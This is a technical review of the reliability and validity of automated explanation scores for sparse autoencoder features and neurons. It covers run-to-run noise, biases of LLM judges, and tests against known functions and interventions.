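An ICC can be low because the measurement is noisy or because the features hardly differ, so equally precise measurements can have very different ICCs. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the ICC is 0.9 when the features' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, but only 0.14 when the averages have a standard deviation of 0.02.

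Detection seems to be close to the second case. The published figures for Pythia imply that a feature's score varied by about 0.05 between draws, while the features' long-run averages differed by only about 0.02. The test used ten active and ten inactive passages, so a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The ICC is low (0.18) even though only about one answer in 20 changes, because most features score about the same. Many features also tie on such a coarse scale, so the top ten depends partly on how the code breaks ties. The scores are still unreliable for picking out the best features, because a ranking is mostly noise when the differences between features are smaller than the variation between draws.

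The paper concludes that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, including paraphrase. But its average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Paulo and colleagues had reported medians of about 0.76 in their pipeline. A judge that can barely do the task will give unstable answers, so the low ICC may reflect this version of fuzzing more than fuzzing in general.

Changing the corpus raises a different problem, because a feature can respond to different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature's explanations were about products and services on the Pile and about disclosures on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Both scores could be accurate. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but point out that agreement is also poor between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two collections of general web text. The Pile is more mixed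 than that, since it also contains academic writing and dialogue. A new corpus also means new passages, so we should expect at least as much disagreement as between two draws from the same corpus.

### Simulation scores that moved together

In the simulation results, the average scores for Pythia and Apertus rose and fell together across the five draws. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The two models have completely different features, so independent random draws shouldn't produce this pattern. Something in the test must have affected most features at once. Perhaps the code reset its random seed for every feature, as Neuronpedia's fuzzing code does, and so picked passages of the same ranks in the same order each time.

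Shared shifts matter because the version of the ICC used for draws counts any change in a feature's score as noise, even if every feature moves by the same amount. These shifts can push the ICC below zero, so a negative value doesn't show that rankings are what the paper calls "less consistent than chance". A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very low, and the top-ten overlap, which shared shifts don't affect, was at chance level.

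The test may have been unusually noisy. The paper describes simulation as predicting the activation of each token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per passage. If a score is the correlation between only ten pairs of numbers, chance will typically move it by about 0.3 when the true correlation is near zero. Simulation can be much steadier than this, as Chen's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 between two sets of passages.

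### The share due to architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three types of SAE for each model. In their variance decomposition, the type of SAE accounts for at most 2% of the variance on Pythia. On Apertus it accounts for at most 3%, except in detection, where it accounts for 15% (the main text gives 11%). For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% and the corpus for 38%. They conclude that pipeline choices matter more than architecture on every metric.

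These percentages make architecture look less important than it is. The five published shares in each row add up to about 100%, leaving no share for differences between features. The percentages also compare changes in individual scores with changes in averages. When the draw changes, researchers can follow each feature and count every change in its score. A different SAE has no matching features, so they can count only the difference in average scores, and averages vary much less than individual scores. For simulation on Pythia, computing the shares this way from the published summary figures gives nearly the same percentages as the paper.

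How much each choice changes the average matters more for comparing SAEs. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest averages on Pythia.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw (5) | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| Corpus (4) | 0.14 | 0.033 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| SAE type (3) | 0.15 | 0.021 |

Measured this way, the type of SAE matters about as much as the corpus, and more than the explainer or the wording. The paper's warning still holds, because a gap between two SAEs tested on different corpora could easily come from the corpora. Even the 15% for detection on Apertus is doubtful. It comes from a BatchTopK SAE that averaged 0.70, against 0.62 for the other two types, but the same SAE averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, with the same corpus and explainer.

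### Why an average can be stable

Chanin ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE has about 65,000 features and belongs to Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. Each run sampled 1,000 features. The average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the average. On three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1, the standard deviation was 0.003 or 0.004.

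Chanin turns this into the smallest difference that a researcher should trust when comparing two SAEs after one run of each:

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2 = 2.78 × 0.004 × 1.41 ≈ 0.016

The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The value of t, 2.78, is for a 95% confidence level with s estimated from only five runs. With five runs of each SAE, the same approach gives a threshold of about 0.006.

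The average can be this steady even if the scores for single features are unstable. SAEBench uses fourteen passages per feature, so one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.07. If every feature's score varied by that much, independently of the others, the average of 1,000 features would vary by 0.07/√1000, or about 0.002. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.002 when all five runs used the same 1,000 features. The remaining variation in the main experiment would then come from sampling different features each time.

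Averaging over features reduces noise only if their errors are independent. On both Pythia and Apertus, the simulation scores of different features moved together, so the averages swung by about 0.6 even though each covered well over a hundred features. Adding more features would not have fixed this. The threshold of 0.016 accounts only for variation between seeds, not for the effect of a different corpus, judge or explainer, or of another training run of the same kind of SAE.

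### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Training the same SAE again can change its score. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a type that learns several nested dictionaries at once, three times each. The versions differed in how many nested sizes each training step used. Chanin scored them repeatedly during training. Differences between versions accounted for 16% of the variance in scores, and differences between training runs of the same version accounted for 11%. Changes between checkpoints of the same run accounted for 72%, which includes real improvement as well as noise.

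In simulations with pure noise, the version's share exceeded 10% about 2% of the time, so Chanin counts 16% as weak evidence of a real difference. Across the three sets of training runs, two different versions got the highest automated interpretability score. Someone who trained each version once could therefore have chosen either, and repeated scoring might well have confirmed the gap.

The score did better on four SAEs that Chanin made deliberately different. Its spread across the four SAEs was 1.8 times its fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. If the differences and the fluctuations are both normally distributed, a ratio of 1.8 would put a random pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Chanin's description of choosing a winner from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip for metrics at this level therefore seems too pessimistic.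 But Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so some of the spread may be due to luck in training.

A repeatable score can also be useless for detecting a broken dictionary. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature had another feature's direction. The automated interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after, as expected, because the shuffle doesn't change when any feature is active. But the score on RAVEL, a test that uses features to edit the model's output about cities and other entities, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

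Poor reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of test scores, a score's correlation with any stable property can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A detection score with an ICC of 0.18 therefore can't correlate above 0.42 with a feature's actual interpretability, however we define it.

### Changing the judge

Van der Ben and colleagues never changed the judge, so their results leave out one likely source of variation. The most direct evidence on recent judges comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *C²R* proposes a new way to train SAEs. They used GPT-5-mini to score 128 features from each of five types of SAE, then had GPT-5 judge them again.

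| Type of SAE | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

Both judges ranked the five types in the same order, and GPT-5 scored all of them slightly lower. This agreement is reassuring about the judges but is weak evidence about the SAEs. When Jin and colleagues trained the first four types five times each, the four averages were all between 0.930 and 0.931, and individual training runs varied by roughly 0.005 to 0.012. Matryoshka moved from fourth place to level with the leader. The original order was probably due to chance in the particular dictionaries and features used.

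GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 are closely related. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which used language models to judge reviews of scientific papers, found that two Gemini models agreed with each other on 88% of comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one on 77% and with the other on 79%. If interpretability judges behave similarly, swapping one OpenAI model for another is a mild test of whether scores depend on the choice of judge.

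*From Input to Output* (2026) compared judges from different companies on 250 Gemma Scope features. GPT-5.6-Sol rescored explanations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the earlier scores. For explanations of how a feature affects the model's output, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.81, and the judges agreed 87% of the time on whether an explanation passed. For explanations of the feature's overall function, the figures were 0.65 and 80%. Neither score depends on predicting activations in the way detection does, so these results may not apply to detection. The lower agreement on overall function suggests that the choice of judge matters more when the question leaves more room for opinion.

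Averaging also helps when judges differ. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemini model judged 2,070 records of AI agents at work. One judge scored more generously than the other, but their average scores for each agent set-up had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The choice of judge affected the level of the scores more than the ranking. Explanation scores probably follow the same pattern, since earlier work on features also found that different judges' scores correlate. If so, a researcher could compare averages from a single judge, but comparing one paper's 0.84 with another's 0.80 could mislead if the papers used different judges.

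### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before interpreting its scores. Their Stability Check repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw, and then computes the ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and the top-k lift, which should be at least 2. If either falls short, they advise against using the scores for comparisons between papers, or at least urge caution. They describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee validity.

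They also ask every paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- how many activating examples it used and how it chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability.

The list doesn't include the judge, presumably because the experiments used the same one throughout. Because judges differ, the judge's name and version belong on the list too.

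The two thresholds suit researchers who select individual features. They are less suitable for comparing dictionaries, because an average over 1,000 features can be precise even when the ICC is low. It would be better to repeat the whole comparison, including training the SAEs where possible, and report how much the averages vary. Repeating only the scoring is cheap. Chanin spent about $30 on OpenAI's models for the repeated interpretability tests on four SAEs.

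Researchers who fail the check can average several draws for each feature. If a single score has reliability ICC, the average of m independent scores has reliability

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Detection has an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. On Apertus, its ICC is 0.07 and it would need about 40 draws.

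## Coherent examples and fluent wording

Averaging many draws makes a score steadier, but it can't remove a consistent bias in the judge's scores. One possible bias is toward explanations that sound right. An explanation can sound right because the examples behind it share a theme, even if the feature responds to something else, or because it is fluently worded.

### One neuron, three patterns

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a shared theme can mislead. BERT is an older language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They looked at the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 in several datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia,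 the top ones described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

Pairs of annotators helped test how common this was by reading sets of ten sentences and noting any pattern shared by at least three of them. Each set contained a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction (a mix of all 768 numbers in random proportions), or sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

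| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's strongest examples | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction's strongest examples | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a pattern covered about seven of the ten strongest example sentences. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and a neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions, which serve as a null model, produced patterns as often as the neurons did. A clear pattern in a neuron's examples therefore isn't evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent the concept the examples share.

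### Why the strongest examples look alike

Part of the cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let e and e′ be the lists of numbers for two sentences. Their activations are v·e and v·e′, and the gap between them has a limit:

|v·e − v·e′| ≤ ‖e − e′‖

If one question about a song makes the top ten, very similar questions will probably make it too, whatever v represents. The top ten then partly reflects one group of similar sentences at the edge of the dataset. Other datasets have different sentences at their edges, so they produce different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish the four datasets using only BERT's activations. Unusual sentences also recur across neurons, with the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filling 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. But the patterns persisted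 after the researchers removed the most outlying 10%, so a few odd sentences can't be the whole explanation.

People's readiness to see patterns also contributes. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. For about 1.6% of pairs of neurons and words, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as activation increased in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to such trends because they show only one end of the range.

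The same problem can raise an explanation's score. If the test passages are also among the Quora passages that activate neuron 221 most strongly, a judge told that the neuron responds to questions about songs will pick them out easily. The explanation would fail on the novels, but a test with only one dataset can't show that. We shouldn't assume that the 80% or the 2.5 holds for SAEs, because BERT's neurons have a value for every sentence, whereas SAE features are inactive most of the time, and because the annotators were people rather than language models.

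Explainers still often see only the strongest examples. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up Neuronpedia's explanations for Gemma 3 features that seemed to track summary quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had written every explanation from the feature's top-activating examples. Only a few of the explanations related directly to evaluating summaries, and many were about numbers and code. The explanations may have missed what the features do, or the method for selecting features may have picked unrelated ones.

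### Coffee, coffins and poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) checked published explanations that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers wrote short texts to see where the features were active, and several features did not match their descriptions.

| Published explanation, in short | What the feature did |
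|---|---|
| References to coffee | Responded to "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Responded to "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Ignored "coffee" alone but responded to "cup of poison" |
| Climate change and its impacts | Was active on 96.67% of all tokens |

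The first and fourth explanations are easy mistakes to make from examples. In ordinary text, "coff" is usually the start of "coffee", and a cup is much more likely to hold coffee than poison, so the examples share a topic that the feature doesn't follow. Detection with random inactive passages would rarely catch the first mistake, because few of those passages mention coffins. The climate change feature is active on nearly every token, so researchers would struggle to find inactive passages for a test.

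Precise wording can also make features seem more distinct than they are. Five features in one layer have different descriptions involving coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms, and we would expect one by chance.

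These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often published explanations are wrong. The same study found features that fit their descriptions well, including another coffee feature that also works in German and Japanese. It doesn't report judges' scores for any of the explanations.

### Predicting activations and rating the fit

When a judge has to predict activations, appealing wording raises the score only if it leads to more correct answers. Rubric ratings lack this check, so a plausible explanation can get a high rating without predicting anything.

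*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric that directly rewards coherent examples. GPT-4o reads only passages where the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. In a single reply, it gives a score from 1 ("no discernible pattern") to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions) and then an explanation, so the score rates the examples rather than the explanation. Neuron 221's questions about songs would probably score very high.

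Raising the activation threshold raised the average score in this study. We would expect this if the strongest examples look most alike, but a higher threshold also removes features, and the remaining ones may be clearer. In one published case that looks like a more serious failure, GPT-4o described a feature as responding to words such as "each", "neither" and "both", and reported no exceptions. But the three passages printed with this explanation are all about moving on to the next thing, and the marked words are "next", "on" and "onto". GPT-4o may have seen other passages, or the paper may have printed the wrong ones.

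*From Input to Output* uses both kinds of score. For its input score, a language model reads the explanation and writes some passages that should activate the feature and others on closely related subjects that should not. The network's activations show whether each prediction is right. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so an explanation with rates of 0.95 and 0.30 gets only 0.46. For its functional score, a language model reads the evidence and rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects what activates the feature with its effect on the output. Activations cannot show that this rating is wrong. The input score can also miss mistakes. If the explanation is "references to coffee", the related passages would probably be about tea, so a feature that responds to "coff" could pass without being tested on "coffin".

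An experiment with images shows why the type of score matters. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, and varied only the explanation given with it. The first two rows of the table show the average results, and the other two are derived from them.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
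|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| Answers accepted, if half are right | 67.2% | 78.9% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Balanced accuracy hardly changed because the loss from accepting more wrong answers nearly cancelled out the gain from accepting more right ones. A score that counted accepted answers, as a rubric does, would have risen by almost 12 points.

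Cai and colleagues separate these effects using signal detection theory. If H is the share of right answers accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the judge distinguishes correct explanations from incorrect ones, and c measures its tendency to reject explanations. Plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average, making the judge more likely to accept them, with no clear change in d′.

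The judges responded more to the content of the explanations than to their style. Generic text with no specific support made them slightly less likely to accept an answer. Plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, compared with 12.5 points for arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical techniques had no greater effect. This suggests that a specific, reasonable account of a feature's examples is more likely to mislead a judge than eloquent writing. Explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by an average of about 20 points for open models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

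Fluent writing seems to help little when the judge has to make predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model used explanations to predict another model's answers to questions about a text. Rewriting the most influential evidence as fluent prose improved the predictions only very slightly compared with no explanation, while putting an influential sentence into a fixed template helped substantially more.

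### Length, tone and citations

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges that pick the better of two answers. They added padding, an emotional tone or an invented citation to one answer at a time. The table shows the median rate at which five 2026 language models picked the better answer.

| Change | Before | Added to the worse answer | Added to the better answer |
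|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |

These judges penalised all three changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was longer. The accuracy of Jev, the model Chen used to score explanations, fell from 100% to 27% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

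Some of this is reasonable judging rather than bias. In the tests of padding and tone, both answers were meant to be correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an emotional rewrite may really have made the better one worse. It is also reasonable for a judge to mark down an answer for an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Other studies disagree about length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges, and the largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini, which is also SAEBench's judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one had extra text. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer answer (0.24 to 0.44), Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges preferred the longer one. The studies measure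 bias differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but we can't assume that every judge prefers longer text.

Length is particularly hard to study in feature explanations because a longer explanation often names more of the things that activate the feature, so a judge may be right to give it a higher score.

None of these experiments varies confidence alone. The closest are the emotional tones and the persuasion techniques, and both change other things as well.

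### Text from the judge's own family

A judge might also prefer explanations from its own model family. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between descriptions written by people and by language models. The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so Żatuchin could separate a liking for model-written text in general from a liking for a model's own text:

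y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + error

Here y_ij is how often model j chose model i's text over a person's. The term a_i is the general appeal of model i's writing, b_j is model j's general liking for model-written text, and γ applies only when a model judges its own work. The estimate of γ was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

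Results for newer judges are mixed. Of the 20 models that compared answers of equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that controls matter because a question's difficulty, rather than self-preference, may lead a judge to approve its own wrong answer. Researchers should therefore check whether the judge also approves wrong answers from a similar model.

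There is somewhat stronger evidence that judges prefer output from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never scored their own output, but according to Żatuchin's review they still favoured their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A bias of that size could change the result of a close comparison between explainers from different companies. It would matter less when researchers compare dictionaries using the same explainer and judge, because it should affect both dictionaries similarly.

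Rescoring with a judge from another company, as *From Input to Output* does, can reveal a bias toward one model family but not a bias that all the models share.

### An experiment on wording alone

All of these effect sizes come from other judging tasks. No published experiment seems to vary the length, tone or source of a feature's explanation while keeping the described inputs the same. Van der Ben's group found that paraphrasing hardly affected simulation and detection scores, but they didn't try to make the paraphrases longer, more confident or more polished. Chen's shuffled explanations show that judges use the content, but wording could also affect their judgments.

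A direct test would start with two descriptions of each feature, one correct and one plausible but wrong. For the feature that responds to "coff", these could be "words containing 'coff'" and "words about coffee". Researchers would then produce short, padded, confident, and hedged versions of each description, as well as versions written by models from different families. Every version would have to cover exactly the same inputs as the original, so people would use each one to label the same passages, and the researchers would discard any version that changed the labels.

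Several judges would then score all the versions on the same passages, using detection and a rubric. Scoring the original twice would show how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. For detection, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately, since a judge that started answering yes more often might keep the same balanced accuracy. For the rubric, they should compare the ratings of the correct and wrong descriptions to see whether polished wording can make up for errors.

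The experiment could be small. If the difference between two versions' ratings has a standard deviation of one point across features, about 200 features would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points.

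## Tests against known functions and interventions

Most of the checks so far compare explanation scores with each other. Researchers can also test a score against evidence from outside the scoring pipeline. They can use a unit whose function they already know, such as the output neuron for coffee mugs in an image classifier. Or they can change a feature's activation and see whether the network's output changes as the explanation suggests.

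### High-scoring explanations on new text

Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of check on OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the explanation. They reviewed the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and dropped the wrong or ambiguous ones.

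| Explanation, in short | Active, as predicted | Inactive, despite the prediction | Active, but not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Words for colours | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50 and average F1 was 0.56. The same explanations had an F1 of zero when paired with random neurons, so they contain information about their own neurons. But about a third of the text they describe doesn't activate the neuron, and they miss half of the text that does. The recall test is a little strict, because it counted any activation above zero, while simulation scores depend mostly on strong activations. The same rule makes the precision test more lenient,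 so it can't explain why precision was only 0.64.

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the score did not help identify the best explanations within this group.

Huang's group traced the gap to the choice of test passages. OpenAI's test included only five random passages, which would rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, as with the "stop" feature. Sentences written to fit the explanation reveal this much more often.

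Some explanations are ambiguous. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the vague phrase "related to". Researchers have to choose one reading before they can tell whether an error comes from the explanation or the judge, and a different reading could change the precision and recall.

### Swapping activations between prompts

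An explanation can match a neuron's activity even if the network doesn't use the neuron. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues ran the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and stored the neuron's activation, then ran "The year after 2023 is" with the stored value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

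They mostly swapped groups of neurons, because many neurons share the work of representing a concept. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

- by the score of an explanation that mentions the relevant concept
- at random
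- by how much more active each neuron was on the relevant words than on the other words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than the random ones but much less than the neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activity accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

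The activity ranking had an advantage, since it used the test prompts themselves. But it shows that a small part of the layer had most of the effect on the answer, and that the explanations were poor at locating that part. The experiments provide less evidence about any one explanation. Huang's group found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, as we would expect if hundreds of other neurons still carry the original year.

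### Formulas ranked on known neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scoring formulas on neurons with known functions, to complement their two label tests. Most were output neurons or similar units, whose correct explanation is the class they were trained to detect. The researchers paired every neuron with every concept in a list, scored all the pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Since nearly all the pairs are wrong, they measured this with AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for guessing. The table gives averages over five models and four datasets for some of the 17 entries they ranked.

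| Formula | AUPRC of its ranking | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 7.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 11.0 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 10.7 |

Top-and-random sampling alone takes correlation from first place to near the bottom. F1 and balanced accuracy are much closer together than in the label tests. One likely reason is that many of the wrong concepts are other neurons' classes, and a formula that fails to distinguish "dog" from "animal" may still distinguish "dog" from "coffee mug".

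The test also requires scores to be comparable across neurons, because it puts all the pairs into a single ranking. Suppose one neuron's correct explanation scores 0.6 and its best wrong one 0.3, while another neuron's score 0.9 and 0.7. The formula picks the right explanation both times, but the ranking puts a wrong pair (0.7) above a correct one (0.6). This is a problem for someone choosing which features to study, but it may not matter to someone choosing between explanations of one feature.

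### Synthetic functions and generated images

Researchers can also write the functions themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, compared with the 19 neuron puzzles in OpenAI's earlier work. Most of the *FIND* functions transform numbers or strings. The ones closest to features use a language model, Vicuna, to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly a word is associated with a concept. For "road transport", the function returns 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.001 for "airplane".

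GPT-4 had to work out what each function does. When it chose its own test words, it succeeded on 56% of the concept functions. It tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. When the researchers gave it a fixed list of two relevant words and eight irrelevant ones, it succeeded on 89% without running any experiments. The examples an explainer sees clearly matter a great deal, and people had chosen the ones in the fixed list.

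A judge scores each description by picking which of three examples fits it, ten times per function. Inaccurate descriptions can still score well on this test. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time, while the code it wrote to reproduce the same functions matched their outputs only 23% of the time. The two wrong examples come at random from other functions, so the judge will usually pick the right one even if the description is somewhat too broad. GPT-4 described the road transport function as "ground transportation vehicles", which would include trains. Some functions have an exception, such as one that gives a country's capital except in South America. Only two of the ten items test the exception, so the judge can still get eight right with a description that leaves it out.

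Synthetic functions are most useful here for testing the judge. If researchers give the judge the true description, nearly every wrong answer is the judge's error, because the description is known to be correct. Schwettmann and colleagues compared judges this way and found that a version of Vicuna trained for the task made fewer errors than GPT-4, so they used it for the benchmark.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of neurons in real networks using artificial images. An image generator makes pictures from the explanation, and if the explanation is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to them than to ordinary photographs. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. In each of four networks, the average score over 50 output neurons was 0.98 or 0.99 when the explanation was the correct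 class name, and 0.44 to 0.49 when it was a random one.

This shows that the method can tell correct explanations from unrelated ones, which is an easy distinction. As in tests with generated text, an explanation that is too narrow can also score well. The result also depends on the image generator. In hidden layers, one explainer, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, but it often produced phrases that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" and "nothing". Another, INVERT, was often the best, but it chooses its explanations by maximising AUROC, which the benchmark also measures. *LINE* (2026) proposes a newer explainer for image models and also uses the benchmark. Its explainer generates images while finding explanations, which may give it an advantage in a test made of generated images.

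### Poor descriptions and poor features

A low score can mean that a good feature has a bad description, or that no short description would fit the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to try to distinguish these cases.

| Measure | Test | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes text from the description, and researchers compare the feature's activations on it with those on random text | The description is too imprecise to produce activating text, or is wrong |
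| Responsiveness | A language model rates natural passages for the concept, and researchers compare activations on passages with and without it | Passages with the concept don't activate the feature more strongly |
| Purity | The same rated passages, scored by average precision | The feature is also strongly active on other things |
| Faithfulness | Researchers scale the feature up or down, and a language model checks the output for the concept | Changing the feature doesn't produce the concept |

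Clarity and responsiveness both use G = |2A − 1|, where A is the chance that a passage with the concept activates the feature more than one without it. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is reliably less active on the concept also gets a high score. Faithfulness is

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the largest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs at zero and in at most 28% otherwise, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20.

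One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages that strongly activate the feature do contain the word. This suggests a good feature with a careless description. But responsiveness is probably also high because the inactive passages lack other uses of "belt". The same kind of gap keeps the "stop" explanation from scoring poorly in detection.

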